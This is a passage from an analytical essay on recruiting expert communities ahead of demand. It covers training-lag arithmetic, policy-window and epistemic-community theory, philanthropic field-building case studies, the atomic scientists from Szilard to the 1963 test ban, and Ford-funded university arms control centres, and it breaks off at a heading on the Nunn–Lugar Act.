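# Building expert communities before a risk is widely recognised: lessons from nuclear weapons, biosecurity, climate and other cases

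## What recruiting ahead of demand means, and how to judge it

Field-building is deliberate work to create a community of experts on a subject, through fellowships, university centres, courses, journals and meetings. It usually follows demand. A government or an industry wants people who understand reactors or bank failures and offers them posts, and universities expand to train them. Recruiting ahead of demand means training or hiring people for a subject before there are many paid posts or requests for advice in it. People have occasionally done this for dangers that few officials, employers or voters yet took seriously.

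Their reason was that demand for experts can grow much faster than experts can be trained. A doctorate alone commonly takes five years or more, and most people who finish one need some further years of practice before a minister should rely on their judgement. Demand can appear within weeks of a trigger event, meaning an attack, accident, discovery or political change that makes a risk widely recognised. A government that starts recruiting only after the event will be short of experts for most of the period in which it wants them. But having to recruit so early is also a gamble, since the event may come decades late, or never, or in a form for which nobody trained.

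### The arithmetic of the training lag

Suppose, as an invented example, that a programme takes in 20 recruits a year and needs six years to turn each into a competent expert (the training lag). If 40% stay in the subject and each then works in it for 15 years, the community has no experts for the first six years. After that, eight join each year, so its size in year *t* is 8 × (*t* − 6) until it levels off at 8 × 15 = 120.

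| Year of the trigger event | Experts on hand if recruiting began in year 0 | Experts on hand if recruiting begins at the trigger | First experts of the late programme | Late programme reaches 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | year 11 | year 26 |
| 10 | 32 | 0 | year 16 | year 31 |
| 20 | 112 | 0 | year 26 | year 41 |

Even the early programme has no experts ready in year 5, though 100 people are in training and the first of them finish in year 6. The figures for years 10 and 20 are a little too high. If people leave at random, after the same average of 15 years, 28 experts remain in year 10 and 73 in year 20.

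Spending more on recruitment after the event doesn't shorten the wait for new experts. A government that recruits 200 people a year instead of 20 still waits six years, and then gains 80 experts a year. Shortening the lag helps far more, most obviously by retraining people from neighbouring fields, who may need one or two years where a student needs six or ten. How much time this saves depends a good deal on how well their existing skills transfer.

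The same example also shows the drawbacks of recruiting early. By year 20 the programme has taken in 400 people, of whom 112 are working experts, 120 are still in training and 168 have left to do something else. A trigger is also not guaranteed. If the chance of one is 5% a year, there is a 26% chance that it comes within the first six years, before anyone is ready, and a 36% chance that twenty years pass without one. Until it comes, the experts need interim work, meaning useful paid work that keeps them in practice while there is no demand for their specialty.

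### Policy windows and epistemic communities

Two ideas from political science apply to the wait for demand. One is the policy window, which John Kingdon proposed in his 1984 book on American federal politics, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three streams that run more or less separately: problems that catch officials' attention, policy proposals that specialists work on, and politics, which covers elections, public mood and pressure campaigns. The window is the short period when the three meet and major change becomes possible. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that many windows open and most close before anyone can exploit them.

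Proposals develop slowly by comparison. Specialists suggest, criticise and amend them, often for years or decades, until enough people find them acceptable. Kingdon puts the case for starting early well when he says that, once a policy window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch" (quoted in Cairney, 2018, *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*). In his account, successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

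Cairney's review contains three relevant qualifications. First, some windows open at known times. Michael Howlett's quantitative work on Canada found that elections opened them more often than anything else did, so experts may not have to wait for a disaster. Second, governments can adopt a proposal already developed in another country, which weakens the claim that each needs its own experts in advance. Third, Cairney cites Peter Hall's work on Britain to show that, in rare cases, a crisis is so deep that officials discard the old ideas along with the people who held them. A community that has advised on a danger for twenty years may therefore be seen as having failed to prevent it when it occurs.

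In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special journal issue on expertise in international politics, Peter Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a "network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" whose knowledge carries authority in policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for deciding what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project. Two hundred people with doctorates in a subject, who know each other's work and whom officials could call on, would be an expert community in the loose sense. They would not be an epistemic community in Haas's sense if they disagreed about what causes the danger and what to do about it.

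Haas partly agrees with Kingdon about timing. He writes that decision-makers do not always notice the limits of their understanding, and that it often takes a crisis or shock before they look for help. Experts can sometimes cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that alarms the public. Haas's contributors drew on two schools of thought about whether officials then listen. Organisation theorists expect officials to defer to whoever offers credible technical advice, while students of politics expect leaders to defer only to advice that serves ends they already had. If the second group is right, ministers may pass over a well-prepared community even after the crisis it prepared for, and consult people whose advice better suits their aims.

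One passage in Haas is an argument against recruiting early. He writes that as demands for information arise, communities able to supply it "emerge and proliferate". If that happens quickly enough, nobody needs to build them beforehand. The training lag suggests that it won't, since anyone who steps forward in the first few months must have learned the subject before the event. But they may have learned it in a neighbouring field without a field-builder's help, in which case the builders' recruits were useful but hardly necessary. Much of the disagreement about particular cases is over whether those recruits were needed.

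### How early recruitment can backfire

The mildest failure of early recruitment is wasted money. It backfires when the risk is greater, the recruits are worse off or the field's standing is lower than if nobody had tried.

The main hazard for recruits is oversupply, when there are more trained people than posts that use their training. Labour economists describe one version in the cobweb model, where students choose a field based on current salaries but graduate several years later, when the market may have changed. A funder who recruits on a forecast takes a similar risk with other people's careers. A community can also decay as members leave without being replaced, though this happens more slowly. In the invented example, if the funder stops recruiting after ten years but supports existing trainees until they finish, the community peaks at 80 people in year 16 and has no members left by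 year 31. This assumes, optimistically, that every post continues after the funder leaves.

Recruiting ahead of demand can also increase the risk itself. People who understand a danger well enough to guard against it may also understand it well enough to produce it, so a community that draws talent to the subject can speed up what it fears. Haas acknowledges in a footnote that serious unanticipated consequences are possible even when the people involved believe their common understanding serves the collective good. Recruitment can also distort adjacent fields. When grants favour a new danger, researchers in those fields redescribe their projects to fit, and older duties lose staff. This distortion is hard to detect because each grant looks reasonable on its own.

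Standing is the easiest thing for a new expert community to lose early. An established profession may see the newcomers as intruders and keep them out of its journals, societies and departments, where they had also hoped to recruit. Experts can also lose their audience to political backlash at the next election, however good their evidence, if the public identifies them with one party or one remedy.

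### What Muehlhauser found in young fields

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) looked at how philanthropists and others had built new fields of research and advocacy. He did the work for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He explains that the organisation was funding research on potential risks from advanced AI, then a very small field, and wanted lessons it could apply there.

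That purpose shaped Muehlhauser's choice of cases. He gathered candidates from the organisation's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, an almanac of American giving, colleagues and his own reading. He then chose mostly cases that resembled the AI-risk field as the organisation saw it in mid-2016 and whose history was covered by good, easily found sources. He wrote up eight: bioethics, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, American environmentalism and animal advocacy.

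He concluded that most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, workshops, professorships, courses and centres, have been tried and often work. He also found that fields differ enormously in who pays, whether funders direct the work or just answer applications, and how much growth comes from deliberate effort rather than outside events. This second conclusion somewhat weakens the first, because if outside events drove much of the growth, some of the success credited to these methods may have come from those events instead.

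Two of Muehlhauser's shorter cases show how much fields can differ in their preparation for demand. When the John A. Hartford Foundation took up geriatrics in the early 1980s, it could predict demand from birth statistics, because the baby boomers would grow old. By 2012 it had made 560 grants in the field, worth $451 million, and Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without it. In environmentalism, the share of Americans who told Gallup that pollution deserved more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970, but the organised field had hardly prepared for the opportunity. The big environmental organisations contributed almost nothing to the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which later gave campaigners one of their best legal tools. Senator Henry Jackson devised the bill, its vague clause on environmental impact statements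 was nearly dropped, and the courts then happened to read the clause broadly.

Muehlhauser warns readers not to rely too heavily on any of this. He examined bioethics fairly thoroughly, and says his impressions of the other cases are even more likely to be mistaken. He read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories for the project, but wanted to spend under ten hours on the conservative legal movement, one of the longer write-ups.

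### Two movements that trained people decades early

Neoliberalism and the conservative legal movement are the best-known examples of people preparing for power long before they had any, although neither was a response to a physical danger. The neoliberal project began in 1938, when 26 scholars and thinkers met to discuss a book by Walter Lippmann and look for a path between laissez-faire and socialism. Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947 to continue it. He persuaded funders to set aside immediate political aims and support academics, journalists and think-tank analysts over the long term. Keynesian economics prevailed for about a quarter of a century while the neoliberals refined their ideas. When stagflation set in during the 1970s and the Bretton Woods monetary system collapsed, governments in Chile, Britain and the United States adopted the alternative the neoliberals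 had developed.

The legal movement started more clumsily. Muehlhauser relies here on Steven Teles's 2008 history, *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. One part of the movement went well from the start: law and economics, the economic analysis of legal rules, which developed at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. One organiser, Henry Manne, later ran economics seminars for law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended one. Meanwhile, conservative donors funded public-interest law firms, which they had organised by region. These firms grew close to local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state favours suited them better. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that strongly criticised the whole strategy, and donors moved their money to groups with longer-term intellectual aims,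 including the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers.

Teles warns that copying these organisations would be the wrong lesson, because each addressed a particular weakness of its own movement at the time. Another of his observations applies to any community that must stay active for years before demand arrives. Judges and professors went to Manne's seminars because the seminars were interesting. The networks that later helped to staff the government were a by-product, and Teles thinks the activities worked because they did not aim at that result directly.

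Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for neoliberalism's success may be that large companies and rich individuals could expect to benefit from its policies and paid to spread them. Corporations also gave money to the legal movement. People who worry about an epidemic or an accident seldom have such backers, because the benefits of avoiding a disaster are spread thinly across everyone. Muehlhauser finds environmentalism's success surprising because it had no rich beneficiaries.

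### Why such histories mislead

Successful fields leave far more sources than failed ones, including archives, memoirs, anniversary volumes and professors' accounts of their founders. Muehlhauser's second criterion, the availability of sources, therefore biases his sample towards fields that lasted, although he did include two that barely grew. An example with invented numbers shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose 100 groups each prepare for a different danger, and the trigger event occurs for 20 of them. If historians write up 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the other 80, three-quarters of the early recruiters in the histories will have been vindicated, compared with one in five of all the groups.

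Scholarship on expert influence has a related weakness. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, points out that most research on Haas's concept has looked narrowly at groups of scientists, generally in single case studies. Witnesses can also be biased. Muehlhauser's account of how cryobiologists shut out the cryonics movement depends on a cryonicist, as he acknowledges. One bias works in the opposite direction, because if experts quietly prevent a disaster, there is no trigger event and their work looks like wasted money.

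Even a perfect record would not show what would probably have happened without the effort. Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, but concedes that "it's hard to know for sure". The studies in Haas's volume partly address this problem by comparing policymakers in one country over time, and by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. This is better than a guess, though countries differ in many other ways and a trigger event in one country alarms the others.

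The comparison applies the same questions to nine cases: atomic scientists from the 1930s onward, university centres for arms control, Cold War physicists together with later cybersecurity scholars, the disease investigators of the US Epidemic Intelligence Service, civilian biosecurity, climate science, bioethics, molecular nanotechnology and AI safety.

- Whom did the organisers recruit, and from which existing fields?
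- Who paid, for how long, and what did the payer want?
- What did the experts do while they waited, and did it keep them in practice for the danger they had in mind?
- What event created the demand, and how many years after recruiting began?
- What did they have ready on the day: people, data, draft laws, or only a reputation?
- What went wrong, and who bore the cost?
- Who would probably have done the work if nobody had recruited early?

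## The atomic scientists, 1933 to 1963: the first to see the danger also built the weapon

Nobody set out to train experts on nuclear weapons in the 1930s. The physicists who first understood the danger were studying the atomic nucleus for its own sake, and many of them had recently fled Hitler or Mussolini. One of the refugees, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, had helped find places for others. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he described how he and a few economists persuaded William Beveridge of the London School of Economics, in the spring of 1933, to form a committee for scholars whom German universities were dismissing. He said that practically everyone who came to England soon had a position except him. Although the committee had nothing to do with bombs, it helped keep together some of the people who would later matter.

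### A warning with a part missing, 1933 to 1938

In September 1933 Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, had called industrial atomic energy "moonshine". Walking in London soon afterwards, he saw how it might work. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. If each split atom splits two more, about 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he knew that a chain reaction might make such bombs possible.

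Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction, so he wanted £2,000 to test all 92. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the money and failed. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the idea. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, and it stayed secret until 1949. He later said he had wanted to keep the idea from becoming public. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suggested another motive to Grace: a secret military patent would oblige British officials to look at the proposal and perhaps fund it. The officials did look at it, but they didn't fund it.

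In the main example in Szilard's proposal, carbon and beryllium exchange single and double neutrons. Wellerstein explains on his blog, Restricted Data, that this would not have produced a bomb or, probably, a working reactor. He calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and thinks that physicists in 1934 had good reason to ignore him. By 21 December 1938 Szilard had given up too, and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, and he cabled to reinstate the patent.

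Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, but this gave him only a short lead in physics. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility independently, within about a week of one another. Szilard was further ahead in thinking about the consequences. Since 1935 he had been proposing that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

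### The attempt to keep fission secret

Szilard took this plan to Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10%. Isidor Rabi, a colleague, answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released, because some always escape or are absorbed by other atoms. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium and, with Walter Zinn, detected neutrons from fission on 3 March 1939. Fermi's group detected them too. Fermi disliked secrecy on principle but went along with the majority, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers.

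The best account of what followed is *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, which draws on the participants' letters and cables. According to Weart, the plan gathered support quickly. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to help in Britain, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr drafted instructions to his institute in Copenhagen, though he doubted that such a secret could be kept. The French were the obstacle. In Paris, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had already published their finding that fission releases neutrons. At the end of March, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled to ask them to publish nothing more.

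Joliot's group refused for several reasons. Joliot believed in open science. As far as he knew, the request came only from two refugees with marginal positions in the Columbia department, and he had heard nothing from Fermi or Bohr. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which seemed to them much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that papers circulating privately in four countries would stay secret from Germany. A mistaken American press release then persuaded them that the news was already out. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*.

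On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson, whom Szilard had failed to interest in 1933 or 1934, decided to warn his government. In Germany physicists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office, and a secret meeting on fission took place on 29 April. Weart thinks that Szilard came very close to succeeding. He may be overestimating how close, since a German laboratory could have measured the neutrons for itself.

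The second attempt at secrecy went better. In early 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design. Fermi and Herbert Anderson then measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it would make an excellent moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but George Pegram, the head of department, supported Szilard. German physicists later got the carbon measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and spent the war trying to collect enough heavy water instead. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper that showed a route to plutonium. In June 1940, after two Berkeley physicists published an important step towards plutonium without seeing the connection, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to send him papers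 on fission before printing them. Within weeks a committee of physicists was censoring all American work on fission, with no government involvement.

How much this achieved is uncertain. Katja Grace wrote a 72-page case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted lessons for advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and notes that nobody had separately vetted them. It says his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Secrecy also suggested that there was something to hide. When Soviet physicists reported an important fission result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, no American responded, and the physicist Herbert York later wrote that this silence helped to convince the Russians that a large secret project was under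 way.

### How a warning about Germany led to an American bomb

Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt began as a plan to warn Belgium. In July 1939 Szilard and Eugene Wigner worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and Szilard remembered that Einstein knew the Belgian queen. After advice from Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, they decided that Einstein should write to Roosevelt instead. Einstein signed the letter on 2 August and Sachs delivered it in October.

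Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, the army's representative explained at length that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that the army's budget could then perhaps be cut, and the officer promptly conceded the $2,000 that Szilard wanted for graphite. The promised sum grew to $6,000, which arrived the following spring. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and that spring. In June 1940 Briggs dissolved a panel of the scientists who knew most about the subject, because Fermi and Szilard were not citizens and Congress might object if the work failed.

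Officials hardly used the experts, although they were ready. Wellerstein told Grace that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, had its real origin in Britain, though Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, in which Einstein's letter eventually led to it. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a modest amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily. A British committee developed the idea and sent its report, the MAUD report, to America in 1941, where Briggs filed it away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out what had happened, and his visit helped to win over Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and then Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt. Bush pushed the programme into production in late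 1942. Ord puts American spending at $15 million in the three years before that commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after it.

German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had a head start, and there was no defence against an atomic bomb. The scientists therefore reasoned, as Szilard put it, that the only way to stop Germany from using one was to have bombs ready too. This argument held only if a German bomb was likely. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that it was not, and the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but hardly anyone followed him. At its peak the programme employed about one in a thousand Americans. In May 1945 Szilard went to see James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who asked how Congress would ever pay for atomic research again if it saw no result for the $2 billion already spent.

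### Did the alarm bring the bomb closer?

People who raised the alarm supplied some of the bomb's essential ideas, and Szilard helped Fermi build the first reactor. This led to the charge, which critics now also make against AI safety, that early warning speeds up the danger. The evidence that Szilard's prewar warnings did so is weak. Officials ignored his patent, and the French paper that set off the German and British programmes came from a group that had refused to join his secrecy campaign. But Wellerstein thinks the failed campaign got other physicists thinking about weapons. He also suspects, though he calls this speculative, that the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without Einstein's letter.

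The charge fits Frisch and Peierls better. They worked out the size of a bomb because they feared that Germans were doing the same, and their result reached Bush through the MAUD report. Without it, American scientists might well have kept believing, as they did in 1941, that a bomb was too difficult to build during the war. The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb less than a month before Japan surrendered. If the programme had started a year later, the war would probably have ended before anyone could use one.

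Defenders of the scientists reply, with plenty of evidence, that the physics was public and other states were already at work. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a historical study of reactions to the discovery, describes the prospect of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had independently thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934. Germany and the Soviet Union had official programmes by the end of 1939, and Britain followed in 1940 and Japan in 1941.

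But a country that knew a bomb was possible still had to build it. Japan's programme grew to about 100 researchers. The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists in 1943, and it gained a great deal from spying on the American and British programmes. Only the United States paid for the enormous factories, and it did so because the atomic scientists had spread the fear of a German bomb. Their alarm therefore probably brought nuclear weapons, including the Soviet bomb, forward by some years. Nobody could have prevented nuclear weapons from ever being invented, and in 1941 it was reasonable to think that Germany was ahead.

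### Advice that came after the decision

After Germany's defeat, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's Chicago branch, began to ask what the bomb was now for, but they had few people to raise the question with. Szilard believed that secrecy rules barred him from approaching anyone in government between his own superiors and the president, and Roosevelt died before Szilard could give him a memorandum.

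On 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Seven Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck, including Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, answered ten days later with the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it. The report argued that America could keep its monopoly for a few years at most, since scientists elsewhere knew the underlying facts, and that an arms race was certain without effective international control. It opposed a surprise attack on Japan and called for a demonstration first.

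Their forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, although General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had told Byrnes that there was no uranium in Russia. But their advice had little effect. Days after they gave it, a panel of four senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, reported that it could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials could therefore choose between two groups of experts, and they chose the one that agreed with them. In July 1945 Szilard collected 70 signatures at Chicago for a petition to President Truman, who did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

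Looking back, Szilard agreed with part of Byrnes's argument. He thought it would have been useless to keep the bomb secret until the government had a policy, because governments don't make policy without pressure.

### The scientists' movement and the control of the atom

After Hiroshima, physicists whose work had been secret were suddenly the only people who could explain the news, and congressmen, reporters and church groups wanted to hear from them. That autumn, scientists formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other sites. The Chicago group launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945, with Rabinowitch as one of its founding editors. Around the same time, the local groups came together as the Federation of American Scientists, which had roughly 3,000 members in 1946. Members' dues paid for a small Washington office, and Einstein lent his name to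 a separate fundraising committee.

They first opposed the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department supported. It would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Young physicists went from office to office in Congress, explaining nuclear physics and their objections to the bill. The bill stalled. Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative, written largely by two government lawyers, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. It put atomic energy under five civilian commissioners.

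This was the movement's clearest success, and the scientists had prepared very little of it in advance. They were respected and agreed on the problem, but they had no draft law. The success was also narrower than it looked, because the new Atomic Energy Commission went on to build a far larger arsenal and the act imposed severe secrecy rules.

International control was the larger aim, and preparation for it was more thorough. Bush and Bohr had both pressed for it during the war. In March 1946 the State Department issued the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Oppenheimer had done most to draft. It proposed that an international agency take over only the dangerous activities and leave other research free. The report acknowledged that this plan would probably hasten the end of the American monopoly.

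Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations in June, added automatic punishment for violators, with no right of veto. The Soviet government wanted America to give up its bombs first. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. Baruch's additions made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but Stalin was already building a bomb and may well have refused Oppenheimer's version too. In John Kingdon's terms, a policy window was open in 1946 and the scientists had a proposal ready, but it needed the consent of the Soviet government, over which they had no influence.

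### The price the scientists paid

The movement shrank as the Cold War hardened. Some scientists lost their jobs or passports after security investigations, and belonging to a group that favoured sharing atomic control with Moscow could count against them. Groves had already wanted to lock Szilard up during the war, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, stopped him.

Oppenheimer's case was the most public. In 1949 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In April and May 1954 a security board spent about four weeks questioning him and his colleagues about that advice and his left-wing associations before the war. Edward Teller, who, like Szilard, had wanted secrecy in 1939 and had since led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. The Atomic Energy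 Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before it was due to expire. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in December 2022, 55 years after his death.

It is hard to tell how many other scientists kept quiet as a result, but the hearing showed them that officials could treat unwelcome technical advice as a sign of disloyalty. An adviser who lost his clearance could still write for the *Bulletin*, but he could no longer see the evidence behind the government's decisions.

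### Pugwash and the test ban of 1963

Scientists rebuilt some of their influence through contacts between the two sides in the Cold War. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell published a manifesto with Einstein and nine others that called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Twenty-two people met in July 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. They included Szilard, Rabinowitch, three Soviet scientists and Rotblat, who ran the organisation for years afterwards. The Pugwash conferences became regular private meetings where people with access to their own governments could discuss ideas without committing anyone to them.

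On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scientists contributed to the treaty. They explained fallout to the public, and in 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. That summer Eastern and Western experts met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a system for detecting tests, which gave diplomats a basis for negotiation. At Pugwash in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic instruments to record earthquakes and underground explosions, and Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy.

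Public anger about fallout and fear of nuclear war also helped produce the 1963 test ban treaty. The anger grew after an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into wanting an agreement. The scientists' most detailed technical work was on verifying a ban on all tests, but the negotiations for that ban failed. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty, which made the instruments discussed at Pugwash unnecessary. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain went on testing underground, and most of the world's nuclear tests came after the treaty.

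Scientists also disagreed about the treaty. Hans Bethe, a Manhattan Project veteran who advised the White House, supported a ban, while Teller told the Senate to reject the treaty. They shared a scientific training and a wartime past, but they were hardly an epistemic community in Peter Haas's sense. Most plausibly, the scientists made a test ban seem possible and helped to keep the talks alive, while fallout and the Cuban missile crisis led governments to sign it. Bethe and others with official posts probably influenced the result more than the Federation did.

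By then the movement's founders were ageing. *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2015) records that Szilard started another organisation, the Council for a Livable World, in 1962. He died two years later. Most of his generation had come to arms control through their work on building the bomb, an experience no later physicist could repeat. By the early 1970s some of the survivors worried that nobody would replace them, and they turned to universities and foundations to train successors.

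## University arms control centres, 1973 to 2026

Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, worried about where the next arms control advisers and negotiators would come from. He had attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957 and advised President Eisenhower on disarmament. The concern was shared by McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Bundy was president of the Ford Foundation, one of the richest foundations in the United States, from 1966 to 1979.

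According to a Harvard story, the two men sketched a plan over a pitcher of martinis, possibly on a napkin, at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado. Steven Miller, a long-serving member of the Harvard centre who has gathered the evidence, says only that it might be true. In March 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million, roughly $33 million in 2025 prices, for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Bundy bypassed Ford's usual procedures so that the foundation could quickly make large, long-term grants to a few universities he thought could lead the field.

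This was recruiting ahead of demand in a fairly narrow sense. Everybody knew about nuclear weapons in 1973, and the government employed thousands of people to work on them, but it had much less demand for experts who questioned its plans. President Nixon had refused to appoint Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist, to head the National Science Foundation because Long opposed missile defences. Bundy later remarked that government agencies don't always reward research whose findings they dislike. He and Doty wanted a supply of people who could advise officials without depending on them for a salary.

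### How the universities used the money

Harvard received $3 million, by far the largest grant. Its new programme supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in 1973–74. A year later it had a directing staff of four, led by Doty, and 21 research fellows, and over the next 25 years it had more than 400 fellows. The programme also started a quarterly journal, *International Security*, with Doty as editor-in-chief. In May 1977 The Harvard Crimson reported that Ford would give another $4 million to turn the programme into a permanent centre at the Kennedy School of Government. The centre took its present name in 1997, when the Belfer family endowed it again.

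Stanford began a course on arms control and disarmament in 1970, so the Belfer Center's *Our History* isn't quite right that universities were not teaching arms control when Doty had his idea. The political scientist John Lewis started the course with the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and the law professor John Barton, whom he had met at a teach-in on the Vietnam War. They had found that students knew very little about how governments make security policy. In its own history, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) says that Ford paid for a course and a textbook in 1973, gave a five-year grant in 1974 and offered an endowment in 1978. Stanford did not match the endowment until 1983, the year the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, began paying for mid-career scientists to come to Stanford and work on security. These scientists already knew physics or engineering,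 which probably shortened the training lag.

Cornell got $400,000 over five years, less than a seventh of Harvard's grant. Long had founded its Peace Studies Program in 1970, and its members chose to keep the word "peace" when the other centres preferred "security". In their first project, physicists and political scientists used public records to estimate the harm that the American air war in Indochina did to civilians and the environment. The researchers opposed the war, but American military academies still assigned the resulting book decades later. Harvard and Stanford each produced a secretary of defence, while Cornell became better known for critics of the arms race. In the 1980s Cornell physicists helped organise a boycott of President Reagan's missile defence programme, and by 1987 more than half the physicists in the top 20 American departments had pledged not to work on it.

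The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a graduate institute in Geneva were also among the first recipients, and Ford later supported centres in Britain and Australia.

Two more funders arrived when fear of nuclear war rose in the early 1980s. David Hamburg, president of Carnegie Corporation, started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983, according to Carnegie's *Investments in Nuclear Security*. The MacArthur Foundation followed in 1984. It hired Ruth Adams, a former editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* who had attended the first Pugwash meeting. In seven years she gave $133 million to 655 recipients. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* puts its total nuclear spending since 1984 at about $550 million, spread over nearly 2,000 grants.

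The experts therefore had plenty of work in the meantime. They taught, edited journals and testified against weapons they thought foolish. They also met their Soviet counterparts, first through exchanges that Ford supported and later with help from Carnegie and MacArthur. In the late 1980s, a MacArthur grant paid for American scientists to board a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles and test ways of detecting nuclear warheads. Carnegie also funded dinners and seminars where scholars could get to know members of Congress. Such meetings produce few results that a funder can measure, but they mattered a good deal in 1991.

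### How the Nunn–Lugar Act passed

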